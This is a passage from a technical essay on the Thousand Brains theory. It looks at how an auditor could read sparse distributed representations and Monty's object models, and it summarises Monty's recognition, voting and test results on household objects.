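
### Does each column know whole objects?

None of the recordings above tested this claim directly. To do that, researchers would need to record many cells in one column while an animal explored a familiar object through a small patch of skin or retina. They would look for a code that stayed the same as the patch moved over the object, and for a location signal that depended on where the patch was on the object, not on how it got there. They would also need to silence input from other columns and higher regions, and check whether the column could still recognise the object after several touches or glances.

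Recordings do show that information spreads much further than a simple map of the cortex would suggest. In *Ubiquitous Neocortical Decoding of Tactile Input Patterns*, Enander, Spanne and colleagues (2019) delivered electrical patterns that imitated touch to one digit of anaesthetised rats. Neurons in every area they recorded, including the primary visual cortex, responded differently to the different patterns. Mimica and colleagues could likewise decode almost any of 44 actions, such as rearing or turning, from each of the four areas they recorded.

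Finding information in an area of cortex does not show that every column there holds a complete model, because a decoder can pick up signals that merely pass through the area or arrive from elsewhere. Activity in the visual cortex of an anaesthetised rat can distinguish touches on a paw even if that area stores nothing about the objects the paw might touch. The same caution applies to the studies that decoded complex objects from low-level sensory cortex, which Hawkins and his co-authors cite as support for their theory.

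The usual alternative, hierarchical feature detection, can explain those studies too. As Haueis and Margulies describe it, the primary visual cortex represents wavelengths and the angles of small edges, while a later area called V4 represents colour categories and more complex shapes. A decoder may be able to identify a cup from a set of edges even if the area representing them has no model of a cup. Higher areas could also send the cup's identity back down to that area.

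Hawkins and colleagues reply that feature detection explains some aspects of recognition but not how people learn the structure and behaviour of objects, or what most of the cortex's circuitry is for. These are fair criticisms of the feature-detection account, but they don't show that columns explain either one. Another difficulty for the simple hierarchy is that it traditionally places V4 in the middle, while analyses of connections in the macaque brain rank V4 among the most central areas in the network. This suggests a more tangled network than a chain of stages, which is compatible with Hawkins's theory but also with many others.

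The two accounts make different predictions. If researchers cut off feedback and input from neighbouring columns, a column in the primary visual cortex should still recognise a small familiar object after several glances, according to Hawkins, whereas on the hierarchical account it should detect only edges. The difference shrinks if a "whole object" in that area can be as small as part of a leaf, as the project's team member allowed on the forum, because that is close to what a hierarchical theorist would call a complex feature. Until Hawkins and his colleagues specify what the objects in each area are, a failure to find cups in the primary visual cortex will not be clear evidence against their account.

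### What specialised columns would mean for an auditor

If columns specialise more than the theory claims, a system based closely on the cortex would contain fewer duplicate models of a cup, and an auditor who examined one unit might find only curves or textures. To find the model of the cup, the auditor would have to work out how several units combine their information. The differences between areas in the rat recordings make some specialisation likely, but they don't show how much would remain if the animals were exploring objects.

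This uncertainty doesn't affect Monty, whose learning modules store models of complete objects because the software is written that way. An auditor can count the models of a mug in Monty's memory, even though neuroscientists haven't established how many a person's cortex holds.

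## What can be read from a sparse distributed representation?

The memory of a simulated column contains long rows of bits and lists of connections, all unlabeled. How much an auditor can learn from them depends on how reliably the auditor can tell one code from another and on how the system came to use those particular bits.

### How often two codes collide

There are $\binom{n}{w}$ ways to choose *w* active bits out of *n*. *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory* (Ahmad and Hawkins, 2015) uses 2,048 bits with 40 active as a typical case. That gives 2.37 × 10⁸⁴ possible codes, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. A dense code of the same length would allow vastly more, but the sparse code already provides more than a column could use.

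To identify a pattern, an auditor compares it with known codes and counts the overlap. Unrelated codes also share a few bits by chance. Each of the 40 active bits in one code has a 40 in 2,048 chance of being active in the other, so the expected overlap is 40²/2,048, or 0.78 bits. The probability of an overlap of exactly *b* bits is

$$P(b)=\frac{\binom{w}{b}\binom{n-w}{w-b}}{\binom{n}{w}}$$

In this case, 45 per cent of random pairs share no active bits, 37 per cent share one and 14 per cent share two. Fewer than one pair in a thousand shares five or more.

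The auditor can therefore accept partial matches with little risk of a false one. As for a dendrite segment, the probability of a false match is the sum of *P(b)* from a threshold *θ* to *w*. With a threshold of 20, the auditor can still recognise a code after noise has replaced half of its active bits, while an unrelated code passes with a probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶. Even a comparison with 100,000 codes would almost never produce a false match.

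The auditor doesn't need to see every cell either. Ahmad and Hawkins calculate that someone who checks only 20 of a code's 40 active bits, and requires 10 of them to match, will be wrong less than once in 10¹² comparisons. False matches are much more common with small codes. With 1,024 bits, four of them active and two required to match, one random pair in 14,587 matches, so each pattern would falsely match about seven entries in a codebook of 100,000.

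These figures all rest on the assumption that the codes are random and unrelated to each other. Ahmad and Hawkins (2016), in *How do neurons operate on sparse distributed representations?*, state this assumption and acknowledge that correlated activity makes large overlaps more common. They expect sparse codes to tolerate a good deal of correlation, but leave the analysis of other distributions to future work.

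### Reading several codes at once

A column that has felt only a rim may hold a union of the codes for a cup, a bowl and a glass. For a union of *M* random codes, the fraction of bits that are on is

$$p_{on}=1-\left(1-\frac{w}{n}\right)^M$$

An unrelated code appears to be present if all *w* of its bits happen to be on, which has a probability of about

$$P_{false}=p_{on}^{\,w}$$

The 2015 paper misprints this formula, although its worked examples are right. The 2016 paper has the correct version. The formula assumes that the codes in the union are independent, and that the bits of the tested code are independent of each other. The second assumption is only approximately true, because every code has exactly 40 active bits. It makes the result about double the true value for 20 codes, where the probability is negligible, and at most a few per cent too high for 100.

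| Codes in the union | Bits that are on | Chance that an unrelated code appears present | False candidates from a codebook of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | Practically none |
| 40 | 55% | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | Practically none |
| 60 | 69% | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.04 |
| 80 | 79% | 0.0001 | 10 |
| 100 | 86% | 0.0025 | 250 |

The union stays readable as many codes are added, then quickly becomes ambiguous. With 60 codes, the auditor would probably recover the exact list. With 100, the auditor would find about 350 candidates in the codebook and could not tell from the union which 100 were real.

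Allowing for noise adds almost no false matches when the auditor reads a single code, but it makes reading a union fail with fewer codes in it. Suppose the auditor accepts a code when 30 of its 40 bits are on, because some cells are unreliable. With 20 codes in the union, the chance of a false match is still less than one in ten million. With 40 codes it is about 0.6 per cent, so the codebook returns roughly 600 false candidates. If the auditor lowers the threshold to 20 bits, a union of only 20 codes returns about 1,600.

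Ahmad and Hawkins point out that the calculation for exact matches is the same as for a Bloom filter, a data structure used to test whether an item belongs to a set without storing a list of the items. A Bloom filter can give false positives but not false negatives, and the same is true of a union without noise. If even one bit of the bowl's code is off in such a union, the column is not considering the bowl. An auditor can therefore rule out a known candidate with more confidence than they can confirm one.

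This test works only for objects in the codebook. A union of 20 codes has about 668 active bits, which contain more than 10⁶⁴ different sets of 40 bits. Without a codebook, an auditor can't tell from a single snapshot which 20 of those sets are the codes. With many snapshots, the auditor could look for groups of bits that always turn on and off together, but would miss any object that didn't appear during the recording.

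In a larger layer, a union can hold more codes before false matches become likely. Ahmad and Hawkins calculate that in a layer of 65,536 cells, with 40 active per code, a union of 1,000 codes has a false-match probability of 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Stored connections can also form unions. In one example, a dendrite segment holds the synapses for 10 patterns, with 25 synapses for each, and fires when any 15 receive input. If 100 of 20,000 cells are active at a time, a random pattern has a less than 1 in 10¹¹ chance of setting off the segment. The neuron works well with this mixture, but an auditor who lists the nearly 250 synapses can't tell which 25 belong together.

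### When the bits carry meaning

An auditor can tell codes apart without knowing what they stand for. The easiest codes to interpret come from encoders, the programs that convert raw data into SDRs before a network receives them. Purdy (2016), in *Encoding Data for HTM Systems*, advises designers to build encoders so that similar inputs have overlapping codes. Formally, the codes for one pair of inputs should overlap at least as much as the codes for another pair if and only if the first pair of inputs is at least as similar as the second. Purdy says this condition can't always be met and treats it as a guide.

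One of his examples encodes outdoor temperatures from 0 to 100°F in 120 bits, 21 of them active. A temperature of 72°F turns on 21 consecutive bits starting at position 72, and 75°F turns on 21 starting at 75, so the two codes share 18 bits. Even a single bit is informative, because if bit 80 is on, the temperature is between 60 and 81°F. An auditor who knew only that the data were temperatures could work out the whole scheme from a few examples.

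The overlap still reveals only what the designer chose to encode. In this example, any two temperatures at least 21 degrees apart share no bits, so the overlap doesn't distinguish a gap of 30 degrees from one of 60. Any temperature above 100°F gets the same code as 100°F. Likewise, an encoder that represents the pitch of a sound but not its loudness gives a whisper and a shout at the same pitch the same code.

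A small change to the encoder makes single bits unreadable on their own. To handle numbers without a fixed range, Purdy replaces the consecutive bits with bits chosen by a hash function, a fixed rule that scatters them across the code. Nearby numbers still have overlapping codes, while distant ones share at most one or two bits by accident. But each bit now appears in the codes of many numbers, so an auditor has to read all the active bits together. The auditor can still rebuild the codebook by running the encoder on every value of interest, because the rule always gives the same output for the same input.

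The object codes in the 2017 column model are arbitrary, so the overlap between two codes does not indicate how similar the objects are. Hawkins and colleagues chose the cells by "best match via random initial connectivity". With 40 active cells out of 4,096, the expected overlap is 0.39 cells, whether the pair is a mug and a teacup or a mug and a bicycle.

In a forum discussion of the paper by Hawkins and colleagues, one participant objected that random selection leaves the output layer unable to generalise between similar objects. Another, apparently one of the paper's authors, agreed that this was a problem they had not yet solved. One idea was that the upper layers might represent particular learned objects while the lower layers represented shapes that several objects share.

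The researchers themselves needed a codebook, which was the set of stored codes their program used to score recognition. Without it, they could have seen that the output layer had settled on something, but not what. The codebook would also have applied to only one column, because each column uses different cells for the same object.

The location codes in those simulations were equally uninformative. Hawkins and colleagues say their model requires nearby locations to have similar codes, so that a finger does not have to return to exactly the same spot, but in the simulations they gave every location 10 random bits. An auditor reading the location input could tell when the finger had returned to a known place, but not whether two places were a millimetre apart or on opposite sides of the cup.

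### Codes that change with context

Context also makes a representation harder to read. In the sequence memory, the cells that represent the letter C depend on the letters before it. *Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses* gives an example in which C has 40 minicolumns of 32 cells each, which allows 32⁴⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, representations of the same letter.

If the network picked the cells at random, two versions of C would share only 1.25 active cells on average. An auditor can recognise C in any sequence by looking at whole minicolumns, but the two versions would seem unrelated if the auditor compared individual cells. To read "C after A and B", the auditor needs a codebook entry for that context as well as one for the letter. An unpredicted C turns on all 1,280 cells in its minicolumns, which identifies the letter but not what came before it.

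It is also hard to list what such a network has learned. Hawkins and Ahmad explain that the network stores transitions, and does not represent how long a sequence is or how many sequences it has stored. They estimate that such a network could hold about 320,000 transitions if each cell recognised 200 patterns. An auditor who wanted a list of sequences would have to follow the transitions from one to the next and decide where each sequence began and ended.

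### Similar codes for similar objects in Monty

Monty has no SDRs in its default configuration, but the team has tried adding them to the object IDs that its learning modules send to one another, to help the modules generalise. A higher module that has learned what a car looks like should still recognise the car with a different brand of tyre. This requires the IDs to indicate that the two tyres are similar, which arbitrary IDs don't do.

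The Thousand Brains Project's *Evidence as a Similarity Measure* describes how to estimate similarity from scores that the project's program, Monty, already calculates. Suppose a module is sensing a fork and also has models of a knife and a mug. When the module has finished, Monty takes the best evidence score for each object and subtracts the best score for the fork. In the documentation's example, it converts differences between −8 and 0 into target overlaps between 0 and 41 bits. A knife that scored two points below the fork would get a target of about 31 shared bits, and a mug that scored eight points below would get a target of zero.

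Each object that Monty senses in this way fills one row of a table of target overlaps. The program then has to find codes that fit the table:

1. It gives each object a list of random numbers, typically 2,048 of them.
2. It turns the 41 largest numbers in each list into active bits.
3. It compares the overlap between each pair of codes with the target.
4. If two codes overlap too little, it moves their lists of numbers closer together. If they overlap too much, it moves them apart. Then it repeats the process from step 2.

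The result is halfway between an encoder and the arbitrary codes of the 2017 model. An auditor who had identified the fork's code could tell that an unknown object sharing 31 bits with it was something like a fork. The individual bits would still mean nothing, because the lists started out random. A second run could produce completely different bits but similar overlaps. A team member wrote in the project's forum thread about the work, *2024/08* (2024), that they did not want to assign meaning to individual bits and were still unsure whether overlaps could usefully represent similarity.

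Overlap is also the same in both directions, but the evidence score for a knife when Monty senses a fork can differ from the score for a fork when it senses a knife. When the scores differ, the overlap between the two codes can't match both targets, so an auditor can't recover the original scores from the overlaps.

A forum user, blimpyway, raised two further concerns: the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of objects, and a system that learns gradually needs its old codes to remain recognisable. The developer replied that the method had worked with thousands of synthetic objects because each step adjusts only a small sample. When new objects arrived over time, the error in the overlaps rose briefly and then fell. A stability setting limits how far existing codes can move. The team had not yet tested the method with learning and recognition in the same episode.

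Each change in a representation, even a small one, makes an auditor's codebook less accurate. Purdy similarly warns against random or adaptive elements in encoders, because if the codes change, the sequences that a network learned from them become obsolete.

Making codes similar on purpose also undermines the calculations for unions, which assume unrelated codes. If forks, spoons and knives share many bits, a union of the fork and the spoon may contain most of the knife's bits, and the auditor might be unable to tell whether the knife was still a candidate. Such mistakes would at least tend to involve similar objects, but they would still be a problem for an auditor who needed to know whether a system was considering a real knife or a toy one.

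This work is still experimental. In *Any ongoing efforts of bring SDR to monty?*, Viviane Clay told Tech_LingQi that the team was not actively working on SDRs. It had explored SDRs and grid cells at the beginning of Monty and "hit some roadblocks", and had not since found a task that required them. The Thousand Brains Project's *Send Similarity Encoding Object ID to Next Level & Test* lists a test of the new codes as an open task. In the test, a system that has learned an ordinary dinner setting and, separately, some medieval cutlery and plates should recognise a medieval dinner setting the first time it encounters one.

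The same page suggests using the table of similarities directly instead of converting it into SDRs. An auditor would probably prefer the table, since it gives a number for every pair of named objects and needs no decoding.

### Does sparsity make a network easier to read?

Researchers who study other kinds of neural network have often hoped that sparsity would make these networks easier to understand. By sparsity they may mean sparse activations, where only a few units are active at any moment, as in an SDR, or sparse weights, where most of the possible connections don't exist. A network can have either property without the other. The recent evidence on whether sparsity helps comes from transformers, the type of network behind large language models.

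*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model trained with a rule, known as TopK, that lets only the most strongly activated neurons fire. For each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, another language model read the passages that activated it most and wrote a description. It then used the description alone to predict whether the neuron would fire on 20 new passages, half of which activated it. The predictions were right 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers report that this is 43 per cent better than for a dense model with the same overall performance, which implies that the dense model's figure was about 61 per cent. They also examined 20 neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each, such as verbs of planning, loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story.

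Automated scores of this kind need some caution because even a network that has learned nothing can score well, as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) shows. Comparing with a dense model doesn't fully remove that concern, because an untrained sparse network might also score well.

Even if the gain is real, it may not carry over to SDRs. The sparse transformer's neurons were readable because each one responded to a single concept, but nothing encourages a single bit in an SDR to stand for anything. Once the 2017 output layer has learned 400 objects, a typical cell belongs by chance to the codes of about four of them, such as a cup, a stapler, a lamp and a shoe. With a codebook, an auditor could usually identify the object from two active cells, but no description of either cell would help with an object the auditor had not seen before.

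Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for single-concept features in a network whose own units don't each represent one concept. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that they train to translate the dense activity of the first into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a common failure in these codes called feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive because a more specific one has taken over part of its role. If a "cutlery" feature failed to respond to forks because a "fork" feature already covered them, an auditor who relied on the "cutlery" feature would miss every fork. So a sparse code can give an incomplete picture even if its units are readable.

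The evidence on sparse weights is more relevant to tracing a decision to its causes. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) forced most of a model's weights to zero during training, then looked for the smallest part of the network that could perform each of several simple tasks. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with comparable performance in training. Disabling only the circuit made the model much worse at the task, which confirms that the model relied on that circuit. Activity inside the model also became sparser as the researchers set more weights to zero, so the two kinds of sparsity may be hard to separate in practice.

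*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single connections and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models. One weight can still be part of several circuits and do something different in each, so an explanation that holds for one kind of text may not hold for another.

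Numenta's simulated columns start with sparse connections as well as sparse activity, but the connections become denser as the columns learn. In the 2017 model, exploring an object with 10 features activates about 100 of the 2,400 input cells in total. An output cell that belongs to four objects may therefore connect to nearly 400 input cells, or about 15 per cent of the layer, and nothing marks which connections belong to which object.

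An auditor who has the codebook can still separate them. The 40 cells that represent the cup have few other objects in common, so the input cells to which nearly all 40 connect must belong to the cup. The auditor would thus recover the column's stored model of the cup as a list of about 100 input cells. To turn the list into a rim, a wall and a handle at particular places, the auditor would need two more codebooks, one for features and one for locations.

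## How does Monty store objects, recognise them and vote?

Monty stores the rim, wall and handle of a cup as points in a graph with ordinary coordinates, so we can find them without a codebook. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) presents these explicit graphs as a deliberate simplification. Monty goes through much the same steps as a simulated column, but uses geometry and simple arithmetic.

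### From a patch of surface to a message

Monty has three kinds of component. Sensor modules turn raw input into messages, learning modules store and recognise objects, and a motor system moves the sensors. The components communicate only through Cortical Messaging Protocol (CMP) messages. A developer can therefore add a new kind of sensor by writing a sensor module for it, without changing the learning modules.

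In the tests by Leadholm and colleagues, each sensor module received an image of 64 by 64 pixels, with a colour and a depth for every pixel. The image showed a small patch of an object's surface, such as part of a cup's wall. From it, the sensor module calculated a few measurements for the single point at the centre. They can be written as

$$\phi_t=(x_t,\;R_t,\;n_t)$$

Here *x* is the location of the point relative to the body that carries the sensor, and *R* is the orientation of the surface there. The module gets the orientation from the surface normal, which points straight out of the surface, and from the directions in which the surface curves most and least. The optional features *n* include colour and how strongly the surface curves. A CMP message also includes a confidence value and the name of its sender.

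The learning module never receives the image. Developers can set a sensor module to send a message only when its measurements have changed enough, so that the learning module doesn't repeatedly process the same stretch of blank wall.

### What a learning module stores

Leadholm and colleagues trained Monty with labels, giving it the name and true orientation of each object. When a learning module meets a new object, it sets up an empty three-dimensional coordinate system and places the first point anywhere in it. After each movement, it subtracts the sensor's previous location from the current one, rotates the difference to match the object's orientation and adds it to its location on the object. This is path integration with ordinary vectors. The module then stores what the sensor found at the new location. The finished object model is a set of points:

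$$\mathcal{M}=\{(x_i,\;R_i,\;n_i)\}$$

Each point has features, plus a location and a surface orientation in the object's reference frame. The module skips points that are very similar to ones it already has, so that the model doesn't become too dense.

Monty can store a point after a single observation. Leadholm and colleagues compare this to Hebbian learning, in which neurons that are active together strengthen their connection, though in the program storing a point amounts to adding a row to a table.

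A camera in one place sees only the near side of an object, so Leadholm and colleagues usually presented each object in 14 orientations, matching the six faces and eight corners of a cube. After the first orientation, the module rotated its new observations into the existing reference frame and added them to the same model. Monty can also learn without labels, by first trying to recognise an object and starting a new model if no existing one fits, but these tests didn't cover that.

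### Hypotheses and evidence

To recognise an object, a learning module has to work out its identity, its orientation and the sensor's location on it, all at the same time. Each hypothesis is one combined guess with a score:

$$h_k=(m_k,\;R_k,\;x_k,\;e_k)$$

Here *m* is the object, *R* its orientation, *x* the sensor's location on the object and *e* the evidence.

At the first observation, the sensor could be at any stored point on any stored object. For each point, the module calculates which rotation of the object would align the stored surface orientation with the sensed one. On a curved patch, two rotations usually fit, because a direction of curvature is the same when reversed. On a flat or spherical patch no direction of curvature stands out, so the module tries several rotations around the surface normal. A module with ten stored objects of 500 points each would start with at least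 10,000 hypotheses, each combining an object, a point and a rotation. Because the module calculates rotations from what it senses instead of trying a fixed list, it can recognise objects in orientations that never occurred in training.

When the sensor moves by *v*, the module updates the location in every hypothesis:

$$x_k \leftarrow x_k + R_k^{-1}v$$

The rotation converts the movement into the object's reference frame. When a finger moves upwards on a cup, the hypothesised location moves towards the rim if the hypothesis is that the cup is upright, and towards the base if the hypothesis is that it is upside down.

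The module then compares the new observation with stored points near each new location. The Thousand Brains Project's *Evidence Based Learning Module* gives the scoring rules:

- If there is no stored point nearby, the hypothesis loses 1.
- If there is one, the match between the stored and sensed surface orientations adds between −1 and 1.
- The match between the stored and sensed features adds between 0 and 1.

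A hypothesis can therefore lose at most 1 and gain at most 2 at each step. If several stored points are nearby, only the best match counts. The search reaches further along the surface than away from it, especially where the surface is flat. The module combines the result with the previous score:

$$e_k \leftarrow w_p\,e_k + w_c\,(\Delta_{\text{shape}}+\Delta_{\text{features}})$$

According to the documentation, both weights are 1 by default, so scores can grow without limit. If the weights add up to 1, the score stays between −1 and 2. Goria, who worked with a version of Monty from autumn 2026, describes the evidence as bounded. Under either setting, the scores rank the hypotheses but are not probabilities, so a score twice as high does not mean a hypothesis is twice as likely.

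A mismatch in shape can lower a score, but a mismatch in colour only fails to raise it, because an object can change colour and still be the same kind of thing. Someone who has only seen red mugs can still recognise a blue one, but an object with no surface where the mug's wall should be is probably something else.

The Thousand Brains Project acknowledges that this only partly works. Monty compares scores with one another, so if colour raises the score of a blue bowl, the blue mug falls behind even though its own score has not dropped. Two possible remedies are to store a range of colours at each point, or to keep one model of the shape and link it to several colour maps.

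### A two-coloured cylinder

The documentation illustrates these rules with a cylinder that is partly red and partly blue. The sensor starts on the red part of the curved wall, moves up and senses red again, then moves right onto the blue part.

Suppose the cylinder is 12 centimetres tall and half of its wall is red and half blue. The sensor starts 4 centimetres above the base, on the red side, just left of the border. It moves up 5 centimetres, then a short way right across the border. Suppose also that both weights are 1, that colour and strength of curvature count equally, and that the surface orientation matches perfectly wherever the hypothesis puts the sensor on the wall. The table gives the running score of four hypotheses, all with the cylinder upright.

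| Where the sensor started, according to the hypothesis | First observation: red, curved | After moving up: red, curved | After moving right: blue, curved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red side, 4 cm up, next to the border (correct) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Red side, 4 cm up, far from the border | 1 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Blue side, 4 cm up, far from the border | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Red side, 10 cm up, next to the border | 1 | 0 | −1 |

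The first observation adds evidence only for features, because the module has already used the surface orientation to work out the rotations. When the sensor reaches the blue part, the hypothesis that it started on the red side far from the border still predicts red. That hypothesis gains 1.5 points instead of 2, because the wall's shape matches but its colour doesn't. The hypothesis that the sensor started at 10 centimetres places it 3 centimetres above the top of the cylinder after the first movement. The model has nothing stored there, so this hypothesis loses a point and falls three behind the correct one in that step.

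Three observations are not enough to determine the height. Any starting point next to the border and up to 7 centimetres above the base would also score 5, since the sensor would have stayed on the wall throughout. The sensor has to reach the top or bottom edge to distinguish these hypotheses.

### When Monty stops

A module stops when its best hypothesis leads every other one by more than a set margin, which the documentation expresses as a percentage of the best score. If the margin is 20 per cent and the best score is 5, every hypothesis scoring above 4 is still possible. The module in the cylinder example would therefore continue, because the hypothesis with 4.5 points is still possible and so are those at other heights that score 5. A wider margin makes mistakes less likely but takes more steps.

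Some hypotheses remain equally well supported however long the sensor moves. For example, if both ends of the cylinder look alike, it would look exactly the same after being turned end over end about an axis through the middle of the red side. Leadholm and colleagues therefore added a second stopping rule. If all the leading hypotheses are for one object, and their set of rotations has hardly changed for more than five steps, Monty reports those rotations as symmetric and stops.

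An episode also ends if there is no clear winner after a maximum number of steps, 500 in these tests. Monty's answer is then the hypothesis with the highest score. If no object has a positive score, the module reports the object as unknown and can start a new model.

### Dropping hypotheses and adding new ones

Updating thousands of hypotheses at every step takes a lot of computation. The version Leadholm and colleagues tested reduced this by no longer updating hypotheses that scored far below the best one. The version Goria describes tracks how fast each hypothesis's score has risen over the last few steps, and deletes the hypothesis when its average gain falls below a threshold.

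Deleting hypotheses is risky because the object may change. Suppose a module has correctly identified the cylinder and deleted every hypothesis about a bowl, and someone then replaces the cylinder with a bowl. The scores for the cylinder stop rising because the new observations don't fit it. When even the fastest-rising score falls to a second threshold or below, Monty adds new hypotheses for every known object over the next few steps. This is called a sampling burst, and it makes the bowl a candidate again.

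The Thousand Brains Project's *Looking Inside Monty's "Brain"* (2025) shows deletion and bursts in a recorded demonstration, and the hypotheses that remain around an object's axis of symmetry. The project also lists a talk on burst sampling for environments with several objects, where a sensor may move from one object to another without warning.

### How modules vote

As in the theory, voting reduces the number of movements needed to recognise an object. Suppose that one finger is on the rim of a mug and another is on its handle, and that each has its own learning module. After each observation, the module for the finger on the rim does the following:

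1. It rescales its scores so that the lowest becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1. If its scores run from −2 to 8, a score of 3 becomes 0.
2. It takes the displacement *d* from its own sensor to the other one, and uses it to shift the location in each hypothesis.
3. It sends the shifted hypotheses to the other module. To save time, it can send only those above a threshold, such as 0.8.

The shift works in the same way as the update for a movement:

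$$\hat{x}_k = x_k + R_k^{-1}d$$

The result is the place where the second finger should be if the hypothesis is correct. If the mug is upright, that place might be the handle, but if the mug is on its side, the same displacement could end in empty space, and the vote wouldn't support anything the second finger is sensing. Two modules can therefore agree on a mug only if each has felt a feature that mugs have and those features are in the right places relative to each other.

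The receiving module looks for votes near the location in each of its own hypotheses for the same object, and changes the score of that hypothesis accordingly. In the documentation, it adds an average of the nearby votes, with closer votes counting more. In the version that Goria described in November 2026, it adds only the strongest of the three nearest:

$$e_i \leftarrow e_i + w_v \max_{j}\,\tilde{e}_j$$

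Here *ẽ* is the rescaled score of a vote and *w* sets how much votes count. With this rule, one strong vote has its full effect even if two weaker ones are closer.

That version compares only locations, although each vote also includes an orientation. The sender's orientation still matters, because it determines where the shifted location ends up. But a vote for a mug on its side can support the hypothesis that the mug is upright, if both imply that the second finger is at the same spot on the mug.

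A vote consists of a candidate object, its pose and a rescaled score. Because modules don't send each other their stored models or the colours and curvatures they have sensed, a touch module could in principle vote with a vision module, but Leadholm and colleagues left that for future work. The two modules would also need compatible reference frames for the object. The documentation assumes that they learned the object at the same time, and notes that Monty would otherwise have to convert between the frames.

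Rescaling prevents a module that has made many observations from outweighing one that has made few, but it also hides how much evidence supports a vote. A module sends its highest-scoring hypothesis with a score of 1 whether it has touched the mug once or explored it for 20 steps.

### Tests on 77 household objects

Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty in a simulator with the YCB objects, a standard set of 77 household items such as mugs, cutlery, boxes and tools. The results below are from their 2025 preprint, which *Neural Computation* published in revised or final form in 2026. Monty sensed one isolated object at a time, and random guessing would have been right about 1.3 per cent of the time.

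| Test | Objects identified correctly | Median error in orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations used in training | 98.6% | 0° |
| The same rotations, with noise | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New rotations, with noise | 88.1% | 6° |
| New rotations, with noise and every surface the same blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The noise included random errors in location with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres, and smaller disturbances to surface orientation, curvature and colour. None of these were present in training. Even with familiar rotations, Monty followed a different path over the object from the one used in training, so it could not simply replay a stored sequence.

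The orientation results would be worse under a stricter measure, because they exclude objects that Monty misidentified and, where Monty reported several symmetric rotations, count only the error from the one closest to the truth. A program that reported symmetry too readily would score very well on this measure. To rule this out, Leadholm and colleagues rotated Monty's stored models into the supposedly symmetric poses and measured how far apart the points were. The models lined up closely in these poses, but not under random rotations.

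Monty can recognise most objects by shape when they are all blue, but its accuracy fell by 15 percentage points without the true colours. This may be partly because the uniform colour adds evidence for the wrong candidates. Some of the objects also have such similar shapes that people would struggle to tell them apart without their colours and markings.

Leadholm and colleagues also compared how the evidence for ten objects varied as Monty explored each one, and the results support the emphasis on shape. Cutlery, boxes and cups formed separate groups. Three cups without handles were closer to one another than to a mug, and a mostly yellow cup was far from a mostly yellow sugar box.

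The sensor's movement also affected the results. A finger-like sensor that followed edges and curves settled on an answer more often, and in fewer steps, than a camera that turned at random from a fixed position. The researchers then let Monty choose some movements itself by proposing a goal state, here a place where its two leading hypotheses made different predictions. Accuracy rose from 95.6 to 96.4 per cent, and the median number of steps fell from 30 to 28. The simulated sensor could jump straight to the chosen place, which a physical robot couldn't do.

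### More modules

Leadholm and colleagues tested voting by giving Monty a grid of sensor patches, each with its own learning module. The patches moved together, like neighbouring patches of a retina, and every module voted with every other. As they added modules, Monty needed significantly fewer steps to recognise an object, while its accuracy stayed about the same.

Voting may not explain the whole improvement. Monty stopped as soon as two modules had reached an answer, however many there were. The fastest two of eight modules would usually finish before both modules in a two-module system, even without voting. Accuracy stayed level, which suggests that extra modules mainly saved time in this test and did little to correct one another's mistakes.

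### Learning from little data

Leadholm and colleagues also compared Monty with vision transformers, neural networks that divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. One transformer started with random connections. Another had already learned from 14 million photographs before the researchers trained it on the household objects.

After one view of each object, Monty identified about 50 per cent of the objects in new rotations, compared with about 30 per cent for the transformer trained from scratch. After eight views Monty reached 88 per cent, although its orientation estimates were still off by an average of 46 degrees. The pre-trained transformer learned to name the objects about as quickly as Monty but was much worse at estimating their orientation.

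The researchers restricted both systems to make the comparison more even. Monty had to sense each object from one fixed position and could not choose movements to test its hypotheses. The transformers received one image of the whole object per view, including depth, but no altered copies of the images, which are commonly used to enlarge a small data set. The researchers added no noise for either system.

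Monty still had a considerable advantage in estimating orientation. Its sensor modules calculate three-dimensional locations and surface directions with hand-coded rules, while the transformers had to learn about depth from a few hundred or a thousand images. The test shows that built-in geometry helps a great deal when there is little data. The study included no systems designed to estimate orientation from depth images, so we can't tell how Monty compares with them. Leadholm and colleagues say that their main purpose was not to prove Monty superior to all other learning systems. The Thousand Brains Project's *Major Milestone Alert 🚨 Two new papers!* made a stronger claim, that Monty "outperforms Vision Transformers".

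#### One object at a time

In a test of continual learning, the systems learned the 77 objects one after another, without returning to earlier ones. After each new object, the researchers tested recognition of all the objects learned so far. Monty's accuracy declined only slightly as the collection grew to include more similar objects. The pre-trained transformer forgot earlier objects as it learned new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

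Monty stores each new object in a separate model, so learning it overwrites nothing, which is an obvious reason why Monty doesn't forget. Leadholm and colleagues reply to this objection that Monty held only about 4 million numbers after learning every object, compared with 86 million in the transformer, and that an earlier model with grid cells resisted forgetting even though its size was fixed. They attribute the resistance to forgetting to local learning, in which a new observation changes only one small part of memory. Monty therefore didn't need a huge memory, but storing objects separately is itself a way of keeping learning local.

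The schedule was also particularly hard for the transformer, which learns to recognise an object partly by contrasting it with others but saw only one object at a time. This schedule is a fair test for a robot that has to learn about things as it comes across them, though many networks don't have to learn that way.

#### The cost of computation

Monty needed far less computation to learn the objects. Leadholm and colleagues estimated that the pre-trained transformer needed about 528 million times as many operations, which fits the "eight orders of magnitude" in the project's announcement. They estimated the operations used to train a transformer by multiplying a fixed number per image by the number of images and the number of passes through them.

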